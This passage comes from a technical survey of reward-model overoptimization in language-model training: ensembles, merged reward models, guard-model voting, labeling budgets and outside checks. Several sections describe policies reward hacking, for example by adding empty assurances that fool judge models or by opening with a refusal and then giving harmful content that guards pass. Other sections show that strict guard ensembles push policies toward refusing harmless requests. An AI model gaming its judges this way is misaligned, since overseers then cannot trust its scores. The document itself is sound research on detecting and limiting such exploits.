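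They attribute these failures to where the scorers disagree. Different models tend to disagree about borderline cases that resemble their training data. On text unlike that data, they may all apply the same pattern, such as a preference for longer responses, and agree on a score that is much too high. Training moves the policy towards such text, so the disagreement that an ensemble relies on can disappear on the text where the developer most needs it.

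### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate scorers require five passes over every response. Several designs reduce this computation, usually by having the scorers share some parameters. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) review the main designs before proposing their own.

One design uses a single encoder, the part of the model that reads the text, with several small output layers called heads. Each head computes a score from the same internal state $h$, so the heads add almost nothing to the cost. But if the heads are linear, their mean is

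$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \cdot h = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\right)\cdot h$$

Averaging the scores of several linear heads gives the same result as using one head with averaged parameters. After training, the extra heads therefore matter only if the developer combines their scores with another rule, such as the minimum or a variance penalty. The heads also share an encoder, so if two responses produce the same internal state, each head gives both responses the same score.

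Low-rank adapters let the scorers differ more. The developer keeps one pretrained model fixed and, for each scorer, trains a small correction $BA$ that is added to some of the model's parameter matrices $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 66,000, or 0.4% as many. Five scorers therefore need little more memory than one, but they need nearly five times the computation, because each adapter changes the internal state from the first layer it modifies onwards. Fu and Xue cite earlier work in which ensembles of adapters resisted overoptimization better than ensembles of linear heads.

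A third method, WARM (weight averaged reward models), trains several reward models under different conditions and averages their parameters into one model, which takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. The averaged model outputs a single score, so the developer can no longer see where the original models disagreed.

Heads, adapters and averaged models normally start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues note that adapters and weight averaging have been used only for ensembles whose members differ in fine-tuning, the less effective kind in their experiment. These methods save computation but lose some of the variety that makes an ensemble useful.

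UMM-RM, Fu and Xue's own design, trains a mixture-of-experts model and then merges it into an ordinary one:

1. They copy each feed-forward layer they convert eight times, so that all eight copies, called experts, start out identical.
2. They train the model on preferences. One expert processes every token and supplies 75% of the layer's output. A small router selects two, four or six of the other seven, which supply the rest.
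3. They replace the eight experts with a weighted average of their parameters. The shared expert keeps its weight of 75%, and 1,000 preference pairs determine the weights of the others.

The merged reward model ran as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, while an ensemble of four took about four times as long. Training the merged model took about twice as long as training one ordinary reward model, or about half as long as training all four in the ensemble.

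Fu and Xue tested the design with proxies of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and a 13-billion-parameter gold scorer. With an ordinary proxy based on TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), the gold reward rose early in training and then collapsed. With UMM-RM, the gold reward also fell after its peak but stayed much higher. Versions trained with four or six selected experts generally had higher gold rewards than WARM and ensembles of four reward models.

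The advantage over an ensemble is less clear when the finished policies are compared. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge, the policy trained with the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons against the policy trained with the mean of four reward models, lost 17.6%, and tied the rest. The policy trained with the four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1% against the same ensemble-trained policy.

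The reward models in this study were also weak on harmlessness. With the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the base, UMM-RM raised accuracy on a set of harmlessness comparisons from 38.6% to at most 50.8%, about the level of random guessing. Merging may make a usable scorer harder to exploit, but these results give little reason to use a merged model this small in safety training.

### A convergence theorem and a counterexample

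Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that a large enough ensemble can make the loss from using a proxy arbitrarily small. Their result assumes that the reward is the mean of $n$ independently trained reward models and that the policy solves the KL-penalized objective exactly. As $n$ grows, the policy's expected gold reward approaches what training on the gold scorer would achieve.

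The proof first shows that, for a fixed KL penalty $\beta$, the gold reward lost by using a proxy is at most a constant times the proxy's typical error on the starting policy's responses. It then shows that averaging $n$ independent scorers reduces that error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Averaging four scorers therefore halves the upper limit on the loss, and averaging 100 reduces it to a tenth.

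The constant can be large when $\beta$ is small, because a weak penalty magnifies the effect of scoring errors on the policy. The developer may then need far more scorers to get the same protection.

The theorem also assumes that the scores are bounded and that, for every response, the mean score over all possible training runs equals the gold reward. This rules out shared errors, so it corresponds to $\rho = 0$ in the variance formula. If the scorers share an error, the same argument shows that a growing ensemble converges to the policy favored by their average score, which still contains the error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic errors to future work.

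*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment where this assumption fails. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, to solve grade-school math problems. A language model read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". The reward didn't use the correct answers.

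When the policy acted as its own judge, training at first worked about as well as training on the correct answers, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer."

Rentschler and Roberts then added three frozen judges from other developers and averaged the four log-probabilities. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned similar empty phrases that most of the judges accepted.

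The combination rule was already fairly cautious, because it averaged the logarithms of the judges' probabilities, which lets a single low probability reduce the reward considerably. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and one gives it 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of only 0.29. The rule offers little protection when most of the judges give a confident assertion a high probability.

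This experiment shows that four judges from different developers can share an error that a policy learns to exploit. It doesn't show how often trained safety scorers would share such an error, because the judges were prompted models not trained as scorers, one of them was the policy itself, and the objective had no KL penalty. Showing the judge the correct answer for just 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse, while adding three more judges did not.

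### Guard models that vote

With guard models, the minimum rule means that a response counts as safe only if every guard labels it safe. One flag is enough to remove the reward. This catches more harmful responses, but it also adds up the guards' false alarms. If each of five guards wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and their errors are independent, the combined false-positive rate is

$$1 - 0.95^5 = 22.6\%$$

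The table assumes that each guard also has a recall of 80%. The last column gives precision when 1% of responses are harmful.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One guard | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Any of five guards flags the response | 99.97% | 22.6% | 4% |
| At least three of five flag it | 94% | 0.1% | 89% |

Under the any-guard rule, a harmless answer earns an average reward of 0.77 instead of 0.95, while a refusal that every guard accepts still earns 1. At a KL penalty of 0.05, a reward of 0.95 for answering makes the odds of refusing rather than answering 2.7 times as high as in the starting policy, and a reward of 0.77 makes them about 90 times as high. A developer who adds guards to make training safer could therefore produce a policy that refuses far more harmless requests.

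To keep the combined false-positive rate at 5%, each of the five guards would need a stricter threshold that flags only about 1% of harmless responses, so each would miss more harmful responses.

The majority vote's large advantage in the table depends on the guards making independent errors. If all five guards miss the same 10% of harmful responses, no voting rule can raise recall above 90%. As the policy learns to avoid the other harmful responses, those 10% make up a growing share of those that remain, and they all earn the full reward. False alarms can also overlap. If most guards flag medical questions about overdoses, a majority vote will flag them too.

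None of the experiments above trained a policy against an ensemble of guard models, so the size of this overlap in safety training is uncertain. Karne's results suggest that it isn't negligible, because guards from four developers all did worse on the harmful requests that the target model answered.

Distillation can make small scorers' errors overlap more, because students of one teacher tend to inherit the same systematic mistakes. Using teachers and base models from different developers would probably vary the errors more than changing the random seed. A developer can check the overlap by labeling a sample of the policy's responses and counting how often one scorer is right where another is wrong.

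## How many judgments from the large scorer does a small one need?

A developer who can't afford to run a large scorer on every response can still use it to label the comparisons that train the small scorer, to label new comparisons as the policy changes, and to check some of the policy's responses without affecting the reward.

### Comparisons before training

Aouad and colleagues measured how much a small reward model improves with more comparisons. Their 70-billion-parameter gold scorer scored 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and they paired these responses into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the comparisons. Each proxy then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward its picks reached at any number of responses.

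This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line against $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The first two fits are too close to choose between, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better than $\log M$ for the larger proxies.

The researchers had a theoretical reason to expect this form. They proved that the average gain in gold reward over the starting policy, $\Delta$, satisfies

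$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer permits. In the model behind the proof, each response in one large pool has probability $p$ of being a candidate answer to a given prompt. When $p$ is larger, comparisons made for one prompt help more with others.

The bound combines the earlier limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on what any policy can gain at a given divergence with a second limit set by the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and about $2pM$ of these are candidates for a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. For normally distributed rewards, the best of $m$ responses is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average.

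The permitted divergence $K$ should therefore grow with $\log M$. If $K$ is much smaller than $\log(pM)$, the policy can't use all the information in the comparisons. If $K$ is much larger, the extra divergence can't raise the limit on the gold reward, and the policy may move towards responses that the proxy overrates. Nobody knows $p$ for a real model, so the formula gives only the growth of $K$, not its value. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-n means choosing from about ten times as many responses.

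The returns diminish quickly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 8.0 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.83 to 3.55, so a hundred times as many labels increase the reward by about 26%. The measured gain may not be exactly that, because the fitted lines also include a constant. Extra data helps more when $p$ is small. At $p = 0.01$, the same increase in comparisons raises the data limit in the bound by 45%.

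Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their proxies with 3,000 comparisons were trained on only ten prompts. Spreading 3,000 comparisons over 3,000 prompts might work considerably better, but they didn't test this.

A small scorer also seems to need a minimum number of judgments. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance at predicting the gold scorer's choices. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't improve it at all. Larger proxies didn't need many fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although other results inside OpenAI contradicted this. The threshold comes from GPT-3 models and may differ for newer ones.

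The pattern weakened but held when the labels contained random errors. Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random, with probabilities based on the difference in gold scores. This changed about a third of the labels, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ still explained at least about 95% of the variation.

The study didn't train any policies. It used best-of-n and an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights stored responses from the starting policy. Real reinforcement learning can lead a policy to write text that the starting policy almost never writes, and comparisons of the starting policy's responses may be a poor guide for such text.

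The prompts were also general requests, about a third of them about coding, so safety training may need more comparisons. A safety scorer learns most from pairs in which one response is harmful and the other isn't. If 10% of responses are harmful, 18% of random pairs are of this kind. If 1% are harmful, only 2% of pairs are, so 300,000 random comparisons would contain about 6,000 of them. A developer can avoid much of this waste by using a classifier that takes little compute to run to select pairs likely to contain one harmful and one harmless response.

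### When labeling pays

Suppose the large scorer has $G$ parameters, the small one has $g$, the developer labels $L$ responses, and the training run produces $N$. By the rule that operations are proportional to parameters, labeling and then scoring with the proxy takes fewer operations than direct scoring if

$$LG + Ng < NG, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad N > \frac{LG}{G-g}$$

If a 70-billion-parameter scorer labels 600,000 responses to train a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the proxy starts to save compute once the run has scored about 605,000 responses, not counting the proxy's own training. Training the proxy once on the labeled responses takes three times as many operations as scoring them with it, which raises the break-even point to about 621,000. With a proxy this small, almost all the compute goes to labeling, so the run only has to score slightly more responses than were labeled.

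The table uses the same 1,000-token responses and GPU speed as the earlier estimates. The last column compares $\sqrt{\log M}$ with its value at 300,000 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Responses to label | GPU time for labeling | Break-even, before proxy training | Relative $\sqrt{\log M}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 6,000 | 35 minutes | 6,100 responses | 80% |
| 30,000 | 60,000 | 5.8 hours | 60,500 responses | 90% |
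| 300,000 | 600,000 | 58 hours | 605,000 responses | 100% |

Scoring all 5.3 million responses in a run as long as DeepSeek's would take the large scorer about 515 GPU-hours. Using it to label only 600,000 responses, then training a proxy on those labels and scoring with the proxy, would take about 64 GPU-hours in total.

Safety runs can be much shorter. Each run in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) produced 76,800 responses. A developer who collected 600,000 labels from the large scorer to train a small one would need about eight such runs before the small scorer had saved that many judgments. With 60,000 labels, one run would be enough. If the law holds for safety training, using the smaller set would lose only about a tenth of the achievable gain.

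### Labels only where the small scorer is unsure

Another option is to use the large scorer only for difficult cases during training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a judge weaker than the system it oversees should request further guidance when it needs it. This requires the judge to identify when it is likely to be wrong.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that compares two responses at a time. Its uncertainty measure rises as a pair's internal representation moves away from the training data. Pairs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, whose verdict replaces the reward model's. Sending the 9.2% of RewardBench pairs above the threshold raised overall accuracy from 87.3% to 89.2% and running time from 107 to 245 seconds.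 Sending the same number of pairs at random raised accuracy to only 87.5%. Sending every pair raised it to 92.3% but took 1,113 seconds.

In policy training, sending 18.3% of pairs to the large scorer raised the win rate on ArenaHard from 28.1% to 29.8%. Choosing pairs at random, with slightly fewer calls, raised it to 28.5%. These are small gains on general tasks.

The results for safety are less encouraging. When R1 judged 42.5% of RewardBench's pairs, chosen by uncertainty, accuracy on the safety pairs rose only from 89.4% to 90.0%, while random selection reached 91.6%. Perhaps the uncertain pairs came mostly from other subjects. On a second benchmark, selection by uncertainty reached 92.7% on safety and random selection reached 91.6%.

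Sending only low-confidence judgments to a second judge can't correct errors the small scorer makes with confidence. Lee and colleagues studied Jev, a cheap commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On a human-labeled test set, Jev rated 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe with at least 93% confidence. It rated no safe responses as harmful with that much confidence. Raising the confidence threshold to 99% cut the confident misses from 11.2% of harmful responses to 1.9%, but would have sent 63% of all responses to a second judge.

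When the researchers sent uncertain responses to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, during safety training, attacks on the trained Llama policies succeeded about as often as when they didn't. But the policies refused more harmless prompts that looked suspicious. Their refusal rate on a test of such prompts rose from 26% to 50% in one run and from 16% to 39% in the other. In a sample of uncertain cases, GPT-4o mini had wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless responses. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, flagged 26% of them, so with a better second judge the policy might miss fewer rewards it deserved.

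A stronger judge may also miss the harmful responses that the small one confidently passes. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed, people labeled ten harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. The ten were borderline cases, since the two annotators never both called any of them harmful.

Choosing labels carefully can still reduce how many a classifier needs. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a blog summary of work at Google Research, reports replacing about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 from experts. The experts labeled cases near the model's decision boundary over five or six rounds, and a 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with them rose by 55% to 65%. This is weak evidence about labels from a large scorer, because the account is second-hand and the labels came from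 people.

### Relabeling during training

The small scorer's training data become outdated as the policy changes. The developer can pause the policy's training, have the large scorer label the policy's latest responses, retrain the small scorer, and then resume.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, in $k$ equal rounds. Each round contributes the reward for a distance of $d/k$, so the total is

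$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

The last term, $\beta d \log k$, is the gain from relabeling. It is largest for proxies with a high $\beta$, which are usually the small ones. Relabeling doesn't change $\alpha$, so the loss from selecting on random noise remains.

The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail when there are too many rounds or each covers too little distance. It must fail once it exceeds the bound from Aouad and colleagues. With the earlier invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a single round peaks at $d = 2.72$ with a reward of 1.36, and four rounds over the same total distance would give 3.24. If gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at that distance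 can gain more than 3.84, but the formula predicts more than that for seven or more rounds.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested relabeling. A 410-million-parameter policy trained for four rounds against 70-million-parameter proxies, and a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer labeled 1,000 new comparisons each round. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy's divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

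Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, but training on only the latest 1,000 also prevented the collapse. Since the first proxy also had 1,000 comparisons, the improvement must have come at least partly from labeling newer responses. The experiment doesn't show whether 4,000 comparisons collected over four rounds are better than 4,000 collected at the start.

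Continuing from the latest policy worked much worse than restarting. A policy that had overoptimized in the first two rounds didn't recover, even with a new proxy. Gao and colleagues' formula also describes continuing from the latest policy, but with the developer stopping each round earlier.

Restarting training can take more computation than labeling. Four rounds of 1,000 comparisons require 8,000 judgments, which take a 70-billion-parameter scorer less than an hour of GPU time. But by the earlier estimates, training an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy uses 81 trillion operations per response. Three full-length rounds would use 243 trillion, more than the 220 trillion for a single run scored directly by the 70-billion-parameter model. Relabeling with restarts therefore saves computation only if there are few rounds, the early rounds are short, or the large scorer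 needs much more computation than the one in this example.

There seems to be no published test of repeated relabeling by a large scorer in safety training.

### Checks by a scorer outside the reward

To decide when to stop training, the developer can save the policy at regular intervals and have the large scorer rate each saved policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts. If that rating falls while the reward still rises, the developer stops and returns to the policy with the best rating. The developer must keep the large scorer out of the reward, as Yao and colleagues did with their judge, so that the policy can't learn to exploit it.

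*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows how much an outside check can reveal. Wang trained small policies to solve grade-school math problems, using a frozen language model to judge their solutions without seeing the correct answers. Every 5 to 10 steps, Wang tested the policy on 200 new problems with known answers. The table gives results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and three judges from the same family.

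| Judge's parameters | Answers accepted, start and step 150 | Answers correct, start and step 150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 68% and 100% | 33% and 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% and 91% | 33% and 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% and 58% | 33% and 33% |

A developer who watched only the judge's verdicts would have seen improvement in all three cases. Even comparing responses with the correct answers could mislead a developer who checked only training responses. Under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of training responses rose from 24% to 39%, mainly because the policy's random samples had become more like the answers to which it already assigned the highest probability.

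Agreement between the two scorers is another possible signal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) defines reward hacking as a fall during training in the correlation between a weak judge's verdicts and the correct answers. In safety training, this correlation can fall even if the policy exploits nothing, because harmful responses become rarer. For a guard with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, it drops from 0.68 to 0.32 as the harmful share falls from 10% to 1%.

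The checks also need enough responses. A rise in the harmful share from 1% to 2% could be due to chance if each check has 1,000 responses, but it is clearly detectable with 3,000. Fifty checks of 3,000 responses would add less than 3% to a run of 5.3 million responses, but even five would add about a fifth to a run of 76,800.

Lee and colleagues used two models as outside checkers for safety training, neither of which affected the reward. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard rated every training response, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rated every response to a harmful prompt. They measured how often the policy answered a harmful prompt with a response that a checker rated harmful but the training judge confidently passed. After training had finished, they compared this rate in the first 50 steps with the rate in steps 150 to 299, so they didn't test stopping a run early.

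This share, as measured by Qwen3Guard, fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, although the decrease was statistically significant in only seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. When the researchers rounded the same probability to a safe/unsafe reward, the share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. Successful attacks on a standard benchmark fell from 29% to about 16% in those runs, so the benchmark alone would not have revealed the increase.

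When the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard supplied the reward, the share of responses labeled unsafe didn't change according to Qwen3Guard, the smaller checker, but rose in both runs according to gpt-oss-120b, the larger one. The rise was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind the increase began with a refusal and then gave the requested content. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses late in training unsafe. No person checked these labels, so gpt-oss-120b may have wrongly labeled some responses unsafe.

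In two Jev runs, people labeled responses that Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial but Jev had confidently passed. They judged only 13.3% of these harmful, though they often disagreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.21). A checker can therefore overstate the remaining harm several times over. It can still be useful for detecting a change if its error rate stays roughly constant while the policy's responses change. A developer can test this by having people label samples from early and late in the run.
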